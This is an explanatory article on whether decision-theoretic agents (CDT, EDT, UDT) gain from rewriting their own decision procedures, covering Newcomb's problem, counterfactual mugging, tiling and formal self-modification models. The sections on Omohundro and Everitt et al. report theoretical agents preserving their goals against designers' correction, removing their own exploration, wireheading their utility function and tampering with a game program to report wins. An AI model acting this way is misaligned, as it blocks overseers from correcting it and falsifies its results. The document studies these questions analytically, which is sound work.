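# Whether decision-theoretic agents have reasons to rewrite themselves, and whether communication between successive selves removes them

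## What does it mean for an agent to want to rewrite its own decision procedure?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the results of its choice depend on things it does not know. The agent can be a person, a company or a computer program, as long as it has options, beliefs about the world, and preferences about how things turn out. Many classic problems consist of a single choice. A different sort of problem arises when the agent will choose several times and one of its early options is to change how it chooses later.

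People can change how they make decisions, but only crudely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* retells a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children. The man expects the robber to kill the whole family anyway, since they could describe the getaway car. So he makes the rational choice to take a drug that makes him irrational for a while. Once drugged, he invites the robber to go ahead. Threats no longer work on him, and the robber's best move is to leave before the police arrive. A computer program can change itself more directly. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, point out that any agent that is part of its environment and has versatile actuators (arms and fingers, say) can in principle modify itself, for example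 by changing its own source code.

An agent has an obvious reason to fix a bug in its decision procedure. The more interesting case is an agent that applies its decision theory correctly and finds that the theory recommends switching to a different one. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) call such a theory in some sense inconsistent, but they add that requiring a theory not to recommend its own replacement is a rather strict condition on rationality. Causal decision theory, which many philosophers defend, does not meet this condition.

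### Expected utility and agent-moments

The standard way to score an act is by its expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights, and an act's expected utility is the average over its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each one is:

EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S)

Here S runs over the possible states of the world. The word "if" matters because the probability of a state can depend on what the agent does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. His mistake is to treat the probability of passing as the same whatever he does. Suppose passing adds 100 to the score, the effort of studying subtracts 10, and the chance of passing is 0.9 with study and 0.4 without.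 Studying then scores 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80, and not studying scores 40.

To describe an agent that chooses more than once, Demski and colleagues separate the agent-moment, which is the agent at one point in time making one decision, from the agent-over-time, which is a collection of agent-moments that we group under one identity. "Self" here is short for an agent-moment and implies no metaphysical claim. For example, the Tuesday self and the Wednesday self are the same person on two days, with different information and different options. The Tuesday self treats what the Wednesday self will do as another fact about the world, possibly one it can influence.

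A policy is a plan that specifies an action for every observation the agent might make, including what it remembers. The agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before observing anything.

### Two theories and Newcomb's problem

In causal decision theory (CDT), the "if" in the formula is causal. The agent should pick the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. A state that the act cannot influence has the same probability whichever act the agent picks.

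In evidential decision theory (EDT), the "if" is expressed as an ordinary conditional probability, P(S | A), the probability of the state S given that the agent does A. An act can be evidence of a state without causing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will too, though the first toss has no effect on the second. Unlike a CDT agent, an EDT agent counts this kind of evidence in an act's favour when it points to a good state.

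The two theories usually agree, but they disagree in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

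| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the forecasts are right 99 times in 100 and each dollar counts as one unit of utility. For an EDT agent, taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so the expected utility is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 for one box and 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000 for both. The EDT agent therefore takes one box. A CDT agent reasons that its choice cannot change what is in the opaque box. If it assigns probability q to the million being there, the expected utility is q × 1,000,000 for one box and q × 1,000,000 + 1,000 for both. Taking both is better by 1,000 for every value of q, so the CDT agent takes both and usually gets 1,000 dollars.

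Critics of CDT say that this answer is wrong, since people who take one box end up richer. Its defenders reply that the problem is unusual and rewards irrationality. But they can also concede, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that a rational person who saw the problem coming would cultivate a disposition to take one box, so that the predictor would forecast that choice, even though taking one box is still irrational when the moment comes. So before the forecast, a CDT agent has a reason by CDT's own standard to become an agent that will act against CDT.

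### Counterfactual mugging and the updateless answer

CDT and EDT both do badly in a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. EDT does well in Newcomb's problem, but this puzzle shows that the trouble does not lie only in CDT's insistence on causes. Vladimir Nesov posed it in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) with stakes of 100 and 10,000 dollars; the version here uses the smaller sums chosen by Demski and colleagues. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, Omega works out what the agent would have done on heads, and gives it 100 dollars if it would have paid and nothing if it would have refused. The agent knows all of this, and knows that Omega is honest.

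| | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss | Value after seeing heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | −$10 | +$100 | $45 | −$10 |
| Policy of refusing | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = 45 dollars, while a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. Suppose the coin then lands heads and Omega asks for the 10 dollars. A CDT agent refuses because the only effect of paying is to lose 10 dollars. An EDT agent also refuses. In Newcomb's problem, its act was evidence about a box it had not opened, but here it has already seen the coin. It assigns tails a probability of zero, so paying is evidence only of a 10-dollar loss. Yet if asked before the toss, either agent would have chosen the policy of paying.

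Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a response to this. Wei Dai proposed it in 2009, in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky's early writing on a related idea, timeless decision theory. A UDT agent responds to an observation in whatever way looks best from its prior, without first updating on the observation. Informally, it does what it would have wanted to commit to, had it considered that it might end up in this situation. (Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, picks the action for one observation at a time, and his later UDT 1.1 picks the whole policy at once. The two agree in counterfactual mugging, because the agent acts on only one observation.) From the prior, paying when Omega asks is worth 45 dollars and refusing is worth nothing, so the UDT agent pays.

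Many readers find this absurd, because the coin has landed and the large prize will never arrive. Nesov anticipates the objection and ends by asking whether giving up money for a purely counterfactual benefit is an example of winning. To make sense of it, Demski and colleagues suggest thinking of UDT as utilitarianism among the agent's possible selves, where the self that sees heads gives up 10 dollars because the self that sees tails gains 100. People disagree about whether an agent that knows the coin landed heads should still care about the expected gain of 45 dollars, though nobody disputes the arithmetic.

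### A strict preference for changing the rule

"Wanting" to rewrite oneself needs a definition thin enough to fit a program as well as a person. Sort the actions available at some agent-moment into those that change the rule by which a later self decides and those that do not. The agent has an incentive to self-modify if, at some moment, one of the rule-changing actions has higher expected utility than every action that leaves the rule alone:

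max EU(rule-changing actions) > max EU(all other actions)

The inequality is strict, so if an agent would be just as well off either way, its decision theory gives it no incentive to rewrite itself, though it may still do so.

Counterfactual mugging with an extra stage at the start illustrates the definition. Suppose the agent learns of Omega's game before the toss and can press a button that rewrites its later self into one that pays. Omega bases its prediction on the agent as it stands after that stage. For a CDT agent, pressing the button causes Omega to predict payment, which is worth 45 dollars. Not pressing it is worth nothing, because the later self will refuse to pay and Omega will predict that. An EDT agent gets the same two figures. Both therefore have an incentive to self-modify, and would still have one if the button cost anything less than 45 dollars. A UDT agent has no such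 incentive, because it would pay anyway and so gets 45 dollars with or without the button.

Nesov's original version has no button. The agent first learns of the game after the coin has landed, when it is too late for an earlier self to prepare.

### Dynamic consistency and tiling

The disagreement between the self before the toss and the self after it is an example of dynamic inconsistency. *Dynamic inconsistency*, a page on the wiki of the rationality community site LessWrong, defines the term as a disagreement between an earlier self and a later one about what the later one should do. For example, someone resolves on Tuesday that if she buys whisky on sale the next day, she will not open it before the weekend, however tempted she is. On Wednesday she buys it and drinks it at once. An agent is dynamically consistent when its later selves carry out the plan that its earlier self judged best.

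An agent can change its mind without being inconsistent. Suppose a smoker thinks on Tuesday that cigarettes are worth the money, learns on Wednesday that they cause lung cancer, and quits. His Tuesday self would have agreed that he should quit if he learned this, so the two selves never disagreed about that situation. In counterfactual mugging, however, refusing to pay after learning that the coin landed heads is inconsistent, because the earlier self had already considered that case and planned to pay.

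The whisky drinker and the mugged agent also fail for different reasons. The drinker's preferences shift as the bottle gets closer. Economists model such shifts with hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward is roughly inversely proportional to the wait. If an agent divides each reward by the number of weeks until it arrives, 100 dollars in one week (worth 100) beats 150 dollars in two weeks (worth 75). A year earlier, with waits of 53 and 54 weeks, the same agent would have preferred the 150, by about 2.8 to 1.9. In counterfactual mugging, the agent's earlier and later selves disagree even though they place the same value on a dollar, now and later. According to a LessWrong article about UDT, CDT and EDT are both dynamically inconsistent in this problem, and dynamically inconsistent systems have an incentive to modify themselves.

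Tiling is a related but distinct idea. A property tiles if an agent that has it is not motivated to remove it from its later selves. The image is of one tile repeating across a floor. In *seeking collaborators*, Demski describes the underlying problem as working out when one agent, the predecessor, will deliberately modify another, the successor. The two are usually the same agent at different times. Demski and colleagues say that the predecessor trusts the successor when, given the chance, it does not prefer to modify it. They add that a claim of trust only makes sense relative to a particular set of possible modifications.

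Dynamic consistency, then, is about whether later selves follow the plan, and tiling is about whether earlier selves want to modify them. An agent can have either property without the other, as two invented cases show. In the first, the button in counterfactual mugging costs 60 dollars, more than the 45 dollars the CDT agent expects to gain by pressing it. The agent doesn't press it, so its decision rule survives, at least against that one modification, but the agent is as dynamically inconsistent as before. In the second, the later self would in fact pay Omega, but the earlier self wrongly believes it would refuse and so presses a cheap button, even though the plan would have been carried out without it. An agent's beliefs about its later selves can therefore affect whether it tiles without affecting whether it is dynamically consistent.

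### A note on the fridge and a lock on the fridge

Rewriting the later self is a drastic remedy. The LessWrong article calls it inherently risky, and even milder ways of controlling one's future conduct can take a lot of time and money. Sending the later self a message would be more convenient, if it could achieve the same result. The idea has come up in research on tiling. Demski (2025) records in working notes from October that the researcher Scott Garrabrant got excited about improving the theorems of *Understanding Trust* by adding "communication" between instances of UDT.

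Whether that could work depends on distinguishing communication from binding. Communication is a signal from an earlier self to a later one that changes only what the later one knows. Binding is any action that changes the later self's options, payoffs or decision rule. Self-modification is binding that changes the decision rule.

Suppose someone goes to bed with a cake in the fridge and expects to wake up hungry at midnight. She can leave a note on the fridge door saying that the cake is for tomorrow's guests, or she can lock the door and give a neighbour the key. If she has forgotten about the guests by midnight, the note may be enough. She reads it, weighs the guests against her hunger in her usual way, and goes back to bed. If she remembers the guests and wants the cake anyway, the note gives her nothing new to weigh. The lock keeps her out in both cases, and it would also keep her out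 if the guests had cancelled and eating the cake were sensible.

The lock removes an option, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Other forms of binding leave every option open but change what the options are worth. In the encyclopedia's example, a worker who wants to save for retirement, but always prefers to spend the money when the time comes, joins a payroll scheme that charges a large penalty for withdrawals. Nesov describes a similar device for counterfactual mugging, a contract with a third party under which the agent loses 1,000 dollars if it refuses to give Omega the 100. After signing, even a CDT agent pays, because losing 100 dollars is better than losing 1,000. The contract leaves the agent's decision rule unchanged, whereas Parfit's drug alters the rule itself.

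"Payoff" here means the utility of an outcome once it has come about. A note that changes how likely the midnight self thinks it is that guests are coming can change the *expected* utility of eating the cake, but it leaves the payoff alone, so it is still only communication. But a note can also bind her to the extent that it changes a payoff, for example by making her feel so guilty that the cake no longer tastes good. One way to sort the doubtful cases is to imagine that the later self already knew everything the message contains. If the message would still change what she does, it is doing something other than informing her.

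## Does an agent with stable goals gain anything by editing itself?

An agent has no reason to leave its later self a message or restrict that self's choices if the later self will do the right thing anyway. The simplest case where we might expect this is an agent whose preferences never change and whose actions nobody predicts. Such an agent can still gain by fixing slow or faulty code, but it is much harder to see what it could gain by changing its goals.

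### The argument for keeping one's goals

The computer scientist Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program, on paper, that may rewrite any part of itself. One part of the program deals with the world and another part searches for proofs. It carries out a rewrite only after proving a statement of this form:

utility of switching to the new code now > utility of leaving the code as it is

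Both sides of the test use the program's current utility function. The right-hand side includes any better rewrites the program might find later if it kept searching, so a rewrite that passes the test is also better than waiting for another one.

This leaves room for drastic changes. If the best action is to press the same lever forever as fast as possible, the program may delete most of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs. It can even replace its utility function, but only if it first proves that the change will score higher under the old one. This is hard, because a program whose utility function counts only chess wins, for example, would have to prove that it will win more games with a different utility function.

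Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, reached a similar conclusion without any proof search. He argues that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification, unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. His example, in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), is a chess robot that would resist being made to care about checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. The general idea is that an agent is more likely to reach a goal if its future self is also working towards it.

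Omohundro allows some exceptions. A very poor system might accept payment to change its goals so that it promotes a marketer's products, and a defeated military system would rather give up some of its goals than face destruction. In both cases, someone else treats the system better because of its new utility function.

### Actions that choose the next policy

Everitt and colleagues turned Omohundro's informal argument into a mathematical model to find out when it fails. At each time step, the agent takes an action and the environment responds with a percept, which is what the agent observes. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A utility function gives each history a score between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies each score by a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, once for every step it has to wait, then adds up the results.

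All of this is standard. What Everitt and colleagues add is that every action has two parts:

action = (move in the world, policy for the next step)

An agent that doesn't want to change picks the policy it already has. In a variant of the model, the second part of the action is a utility function, which the next self acts to maximise. The agent can make any such edit at any step without penalty. Real agents have far less power over themselves, but the aim is to show that an agent could have all this power and still not misuse it. If so, a weaker agent wouldn't misuse its power either.

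Learning doesn't count as self-modification here. A policy specifies what to do after every possible history, so an agent that switches chess openings after losing ten games with one may have followed a single policy throughout.

### Three ways to value the future

Whether an edit looks attractive depends on how the agent values the future. Everitt and colleagues compare three formulas for Q, the value of taking action a after history h:

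Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[u_new(h_new) + γ × V(h_new, π)]

Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[u(h_new) + γ × V(h_new, π)]

Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[u(h_new) + γ × V(h_new, π_new)]

E is the average over the possible next percepts, and h_new is the history after one of them arrives. The agent's current utility function and policy are u and π, and the action installs u_new and π_new. V is the value of everything after that. The agent computes it by applying the same formula at each later step, assuming that the policy in the brackets chooses the actions.

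A hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by that time. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes its present policy will keep choosing its actions, even if it installs a different one. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but expects any policy it installs to take over.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent plays one game per step, scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and wins 60% of its games when it tries. After the edit, every move looks equally good to it, so it plays carelessly and wins 10%. With a discount factor of 0.9, a score of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10.

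If the agent leaves its utility function alone, all three formulas give 0.6 × 10 = 6. If it plays the current game properly and installs the edit for afterwards, they come apart:

| Agent | Value of not editing | Value of editing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | Edits itself |
| Ignorant | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 | Leaves itself alone |

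The hedonistic agent counts every future game as a success because its future self will count it as one. The ignorant agent still cares about winning but wrongly expects to keep winning 60% of the time. Only the realistic agent foresees that it will play badly. Measured in games won, the edit is worth 1.5 to all three.

Everitt and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. It is always optimal for a hedonistic agent to install a utility function that always returns 1, the highest possible score. Afterwards the agent may behave in any way, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving to keep receiving that score. An ignorant agent is indifferent between editing itself and not, so it might damage itself by accident.

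For the realistic agent, they prove that if its first policy is optimal, every policy it later installs will choose actions that are just as good, by the original utility function, as those the first policy would have chosen. If the agent installed a policy that would choose a worse action than the original after some percept, the expected value of installing it would be strictly lower than that of keeping the original, because the agent gives every percept some positive probability. An optimal agent would therefore have kept the original. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

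So a realistic agent has no incentive to self-modify in the sense defined earlier, because its rule-changing actions can tie with the others but never beat them. When they tie, the agent might swap its policy for another that behaves identically, or for one that would behave badly only in situations the agent will never reach.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved a similar proposition. His agent also chooses its next policy along with each action, and he shows that it always keeps the one it has. His proof relies partly on stipulating that the agent changes policy only for a strict improvement, reasoning that any other change isn't worth the effort. Everitt and colleagues drop this stipulation and point out that, with it, even an ignorant agent would not modify itself.

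The realistic agent's tendency to keep its original goals has drawbacks too. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they built it to try random actions occasionally to learn more about the world, it may edit itself to stop, because random actions usually lower its expected utility. And if they built its utility function to change as it learns, it will want to edit itself to prevent those changes, because its current self would rather its preferences didn't shift. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent cheating by other means, such as tampering with the chess program so that it reports a win after every game.

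### Agents that optimise imperfectly

No real agent optimises perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep the realistic way of valuing the future but let the agent be flawed in one of four ways. For each flaw, they work out how much of the value still available at step t the agent could lose in the worst case:

| Flaw | How large the flaw is | Most the agent can lose from step t on |
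|---|---|---|
| Imperfect optimisation | Its choice falls up to ε short of the best expected value | ε / γ^(t−1), but never more than 1 / (1 − γ) |
| Wrong utility function | Its scores are off by up to ε | 2ε / (1 − γ) |
| Wrong beliefs | Its probabilities are off by up to ε | 2 / (1 − γ) − 2 / (1 − γ(1 − ε)) |
| Too much impatience | Its discount factor is lower than the correct one | An amount that depends only on the two discount factors |

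Only the loss from imperfect optimisation, averaged over the histories the agent might find itself in, depends on t, and it grows exponentially. With a discount factor of 0.9 again, the most an agent can get is 10. At any step, an agent loses at most 0.2 if its utility function is off by 0.01, and at most about 1.65 if its probabilities are off by 0.01. But an agent whose first choice falls up to 0.1 short of the best could be losing about 1 by step 23 and the full 10 by step 45.

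Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that does about this badly, choosing at each step between a good move that scores 1 and a bad move that scores 0. With the numbers above, it installs a series of policies that make the good move for 44 steps and the bad move forever after. Measured from step 1, the loss is 0.9^44 × 10, or about 0.097, which is within the 0.1 that the agent's imperfection allows. Measured from step 45, the agent loses everything it could still have scored. If it couldn't edit itself, and its fixed policy stayed within 0.1 of the best in every situation, it would lose at most 0.1 from step 45 on.

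The other flaws don't build up in this way. An agent that optimises perfectly for a slightly wrong utility function is a flawless realistic agent when judged by that function. It has no more reason than any other such agent to install a policy that does worse by its utility function, so its error stays the same size. But if it also optimises imperfectly, its losses can grow exponentially.

How serious this is depends on why the agent discounts the future. If the distant future really matters less, the agent has lost less than 0.1, which is minor. But its designers may have introduced discounting only because the distant future is too hard to compute, and then the loss is serious. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and that not every imperfect optimiser will do so badly. They leave open whether an agent that knew its own margin of error would be more reluctant to edit itself.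 They note that it might not be, because it would reason about that margin just as imperfectly.

Even the agent that ruins itself at step 45 has no incentive to do so under the definition used here, because at step 1, keeping a policy that always makes the good move has a higher expected utility than the series it installs. This agent edits itself by mistake, whereas the CDT agent that presses the button in counterfactual mugging has calculated correctly.

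### The assumptions that make editing pointless

The harmlessness result assumes, among other things, that the agent knows what each edit would do, optimises perfectly, judges the future by its present utility function, and discounts at a constant rate per step. Tětek and colleagues note that, among discounting methods that treat every starting date alike, only this one keeps preferences consistent over time. A hyperbolic discounter does not discount at a constant rate, so its earlier self has a reason to change its later one even if nobody is predicting either of them.

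Other conditions concern the environment. Everitt and colleagues assume that percepts and scores depend on what the agent does in the world, not on which policy or utility function it has installed. Hibbard similarly assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. These assumptions fail when the environment responds to the edit itself. Omohundro's marketer pays for the change of goals, and Parfit's robber gives up because he can see that the drug has worked. Any predictor that examines the agent before it acts also violates the assumptions. Omega, for example, changes its forecast when the CDT agent presses the button. An edit with effects like these can be worth making even if the agent's goals never change.

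Updating on observations is also harmless in this model. An agent that updates chooses the best action for the history it has actually reached. This matches the best plan made at the start as long as its actions in one possible history don't affect what it gets in another. In the model they never do, because each percept depends only on the history before it. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the chess agent plays white or black. The value of its plan is half the value of its play as white plus half the value of its play as black, and it can maximise each half separately. Once it has drawn white, it can forget about black and still do what the plan prescribed. In counterfactual mugging the halves are linked, because what the agent would do on heads decides what it gets on tails. An agent that has updated on heads no longer counts the tails half.

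## Why would a causal or evidential agent want to become a different kind of agent?

In Newcomb's problem, whether a CDT agent gains by rewriting itself depends on when it can do so. Suppose it can turn itself into an agent that takes one box before the predictor examines it, and the forecasts are again right 99 times in 100. If the agent makes the change, the predictor will probably expect it to take one box. If it doesn't, its later self will take both boxes, and the predictor will probably expect it to do so.

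Rewriting is therefore worth 990,000 dollars, and not rewriting is worth 11,000. An EDT agent compares the same figures when it stands in front of the boxes. A CDT agent can't use them at that point, but it can when deciding whether to rewrite itself, because rewriting affects the forecast. It would pay up to 979,000 dollars for the change.

Now suppose the agent gets the chance to change an hour after the predictor has examined it. Its goals and decision theory are the same as before, and the only difference is that it can no longer influence the forecast. Changing would only cost it the 1,000 dollars in the second box, so it declines.

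Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes a similar reversal in which the agent binds itself without changing its decision rule. At 7:00, the agent pays an assistant 100 dollars to shoot it if it takes the second box. The predictor visits at 7:30. At 8:00, someone unexpectedly offers to send the assistant away for another 100 dollars, and the agent accepts because it can then take the second box and collect its 1,000 dollars. If the predictor foresaw this, the opaque box is empty and the agent leaves with 800 dollars, compared with the 1,000 it would have had if it had never hired anyone.

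### Son of CDT

If a CDT agent reliably turned itself into something better, it might not matter much that it started with CDT. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that a CDT agent would improve itself only in part. Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma that the agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Both players get 2 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A CDT agent treats the copy's move as fixed. Defecting then looks better by 1 whatever the copy does, so both defect and get 1.

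Suppose the agent can rewrite itself at time 1, a machine copies it at time 2, both copies can rewrite themselves at time 3, and they play at time 4. At time 1, the agent turns itself into a cooperator, because this causes the future copy to be a cooperator too, which raises the agent's payoff from 1 to 2. But if it misses that chance, it won't rewrite itself at time 3, because by then nothing it does can affect the copy. It decides to remain a defector, and the copy does the same because it is running the same program.

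Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a CDT agent at time t would turn itself into an agent that forever does whatever looks best by causal reasoning from the standpoint of time t. This successor is nicknamed "son of CDT". In Newcomb's problem, it takes one box if the predictor examined it after the change and both boxes if the predictor examined it before.

Ignoring the older correlations can be expensive. In a case that Soares and Fallenstein call Retro Blackmail, a researcher has the original source code of a wealthy trading program. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them 150 million dollars unless the program pays 100 million, but will do so only if confident that the program will pay. The program knows this and can rewrite itself before the researcher decides. If it were the sort of program that would rewrite itself to refuse payment, the researcher could work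 that out from the original code and would leave it alone.

A CDT program doesn't rewrite itself, because it reasons that doing so now can't change what the researcher finds in the old code. If that code shows that the program will pay, the researcher will release the virus anyway, and a program that refuses would lose 150 million instead of 100 million. So the CDT program would even pay to stay as it is. Soares and Fallenstein put the most it would pay at 49 million, if it is certain that the researcher's copy would also decline to change.

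Son of CDT ignores old correlations because the CDT agent that chooses it counts only the results its choice causes. If the predictor has already made its forecast, the agent expects a successor that takes one box to give up 1,000 dollars. Some people argue that the agent would still choose a successor that respected every correlation, old and new, because it would win more money. But the agent doesn't count the extra winnings as results of its choice unless the predictor revises its forecast after seeing the successor, and then the correlation isn't an old one.

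A better objection is that the line should depend on whether the change causally affects the prediction, not on when the prediction is made. In Retro Blackmail, the researcher makes the prediction after the program's chance to change, but from code that is older than the change. Two predictors could also forecast the agent's choice on the same afternoon, one using a brain scan from before the change and the other a scan from after it. Son of CDT would take both boxes from the first predictor and one box from the second, even if both scans led to the same forecast.

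### Parfit's hitchhiker

Newcomb's predictor has no obvious motive, but an ordinary selfish person can create the same incentive. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a traveller is dying of thirst in the desert. A driver who is very good at spotting lies offers to take her to town if she promises to pay 1,000 dollars on arrival, though nobody can enforce the promise. In Arbital's version, she values her life at 1,000,000 dollars and attaches no value to keeping her word.

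A CDT traveller wouldn't pay once she is in town, because paying would cost her 1,000 dollars and gain her nothing. An EDT traveller wouldn't pay either. She already knows that she has been rescued, so if she refused, she would conclude that the driver had misread her. The driver can see in advance that neither would pay, and leaves both in the desert.

While still in the desert, both travellers therefore have an incentive to become people who will pay. If the driver judges people perfectly, changing is worth 999,000 dollars and not changing is worth nothing. If he judges correctly with probability p, a payer can expect p × 999,000 dollars and a non-payer (1 − p) × 1,000,000, so a payer expects more once p is above about 0.5003, which is only slightly better than chance. A note reminding the traveller of her promise wouldn't help, since she hasn't forgotten it.

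### Paying to avoid one's own choice

A CDT agent may also pay to avoid a choice that it could simply handle well. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, imagine a seller with two boxes that cost 1 dollar each. The buyer can buy one of them or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what he would do and put 3 dollars in each box she expected him not to buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, so whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing money:

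0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25

An EDT buyer therefore walks away. A CDT buyer reasons that his choice can't change what is in the boxes. The seller can't have expected him to buy both, so at least one of them contains money. His probabilities for the two boxes must therefore add up to at least 1, which means that he thinks at least one box is 50% likely or more to be full. Buying that box looks like a good deal:

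0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.50

In the sequential version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents. The CDT buyer knows that his Tuesday self will buy a box. On Monday, he thinks the seller has probably foreseen that purchase, just as he would if a stranger were making it, so he expects to lose 25 cents on it. He pays the 20 cents, although he would have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

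A series of deals that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. This one doesn't depend on the seller being right 75% of the time. If she were right only 55% of the time, she could put 2.10 dollars in the boxes instead of 3. A CDT buyer would still expect to gain at least 5 cents, and the seller would still make about 5 cents on average. A buyer would be safer tossing a coin that the seller couldn't predict, but Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that CDT never gives him a strict preference for doing so. A seller who could see that he was about to toss the coin could also empty the boxes.

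Paying the 20 cents is a form of binding, since it takes away the Tuesday self's options. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the buyer can't instead commit himself to buying nothing on Tuesday. But even if he could rewrite his Tuesday self, a CDT buyer wouldn't make him buy nothing. On Monday he would be picking the box himself, after the prediction had been made, so one of the boxes would again look worth at least 50 cents more than its price. He would have a strict incentive to make his Tuesday self buy that box, and if the seller had foreseen the change as reliably as everything else, he would still lose 25 cents on average. The rewriting helps only if it happens before Sunday. The CDT buyer can then see that he would lose nothing by becoming someone who buys nothing, but would lose an average of 25 cents by staying as he is.

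### What an EDT agent would change

An EDT agent has no reason to rewrite itself before the standard Newcomb's problem, because it will take one box anyway. This is true even if the predictor made its forecast before the agent existed. EDT does badly when the agent learns something that breaks the link between its act and the outcome it cares about. In counterfactual mugging, for example, the agent refuses to pay because it has seen how the coin landed.

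The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem if both boxes are transparent. Whether or not the agent sees the million dollars in the first box, it gets 1,000 dollars more by also taking the second. An EDT agent therefore takes both boxes, and so it usually finds no million. Before looking, it would prefer to be an agent that takes only the first box whatever it sees. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, it could then expect 990,000 dollars instead of 11,000.

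The two kinds of agent stop wanting the change at different moments:

| When the chance to rewrite comes | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast | Rewrites itself | Rewrites itself |
| After the forecast, before seeing the boxes | Declines | Rewrites itself |
| After seeing the boxes | Declines | Declines |

Soares and Fallenstein trace part of the problem to the fact that CDT and EDT both pick the best action given what the agent has observed. A policy chosen in advance can take account of how the agent's response to one observation affects what happens elsewhere. By the same logic that produces son of CDT, an EDT agent would turn itself into one that follows the policy that looks best at the time of the change. Later observations would no longer change that policy, but the agent would still rely on what it already knew.

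Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, describes an agent whose initial beliefs already include what the boxes contain. If such an agent follows EDT, it never expects that taking one box would make it rich, so it takes both even when it has full power to bind itself.

### When EDT agents would rather act like CDT agents

In some cases, an EDT agent would pay to behave as a CDT agent already does. Meacham discusses a case from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius in which the Yankees and the Red Sox play ten baseball games. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins 1 dollar or loses 2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins 2 dollars or loses 1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win.

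Whether the agent hears that it will win or lose, EDT favours the Red Sox, because winning 2 dollars is better than winning 1 and losing 1 dollar is better than losing 2. So the EDT agent always bets on the Red Sox and can expect to lose 7 dollars over the series. A CDT agent ignores the announcements, which have no effect on the games. It bets on the Yankees every time and can expect to win 7 dollars. Before the first announcement, the EDT agent can work this out and would pay up to 14 dollars to make itself bet on the Yankees.

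The stakes are higher in Soares and Fallenstein's Evidential Blackmail problem. A trading program thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it 150 million dollars. An honest researcher knows whether the scandal is real and can predict the program perfectly. The researcher sends a letter asking for 100 million dollars in just two cases: if there is no scandal and the program would pay, or if there is a scandal and the program would refuse. The letter explains all of this. An EDT program that receives it reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal, so it pays.

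Over all the possibilities, a program that pays can expect to lose 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2 million dollars. A program that refuses gets the letter only when the scandal is real, so it can expect to lose 0.004 × 150 = 0.6 million. If the researcher hasn't read its code yet, an EDT program would give up almost 100 million dollars to become one that refuses. A CDT program would refuse without being rewritten.

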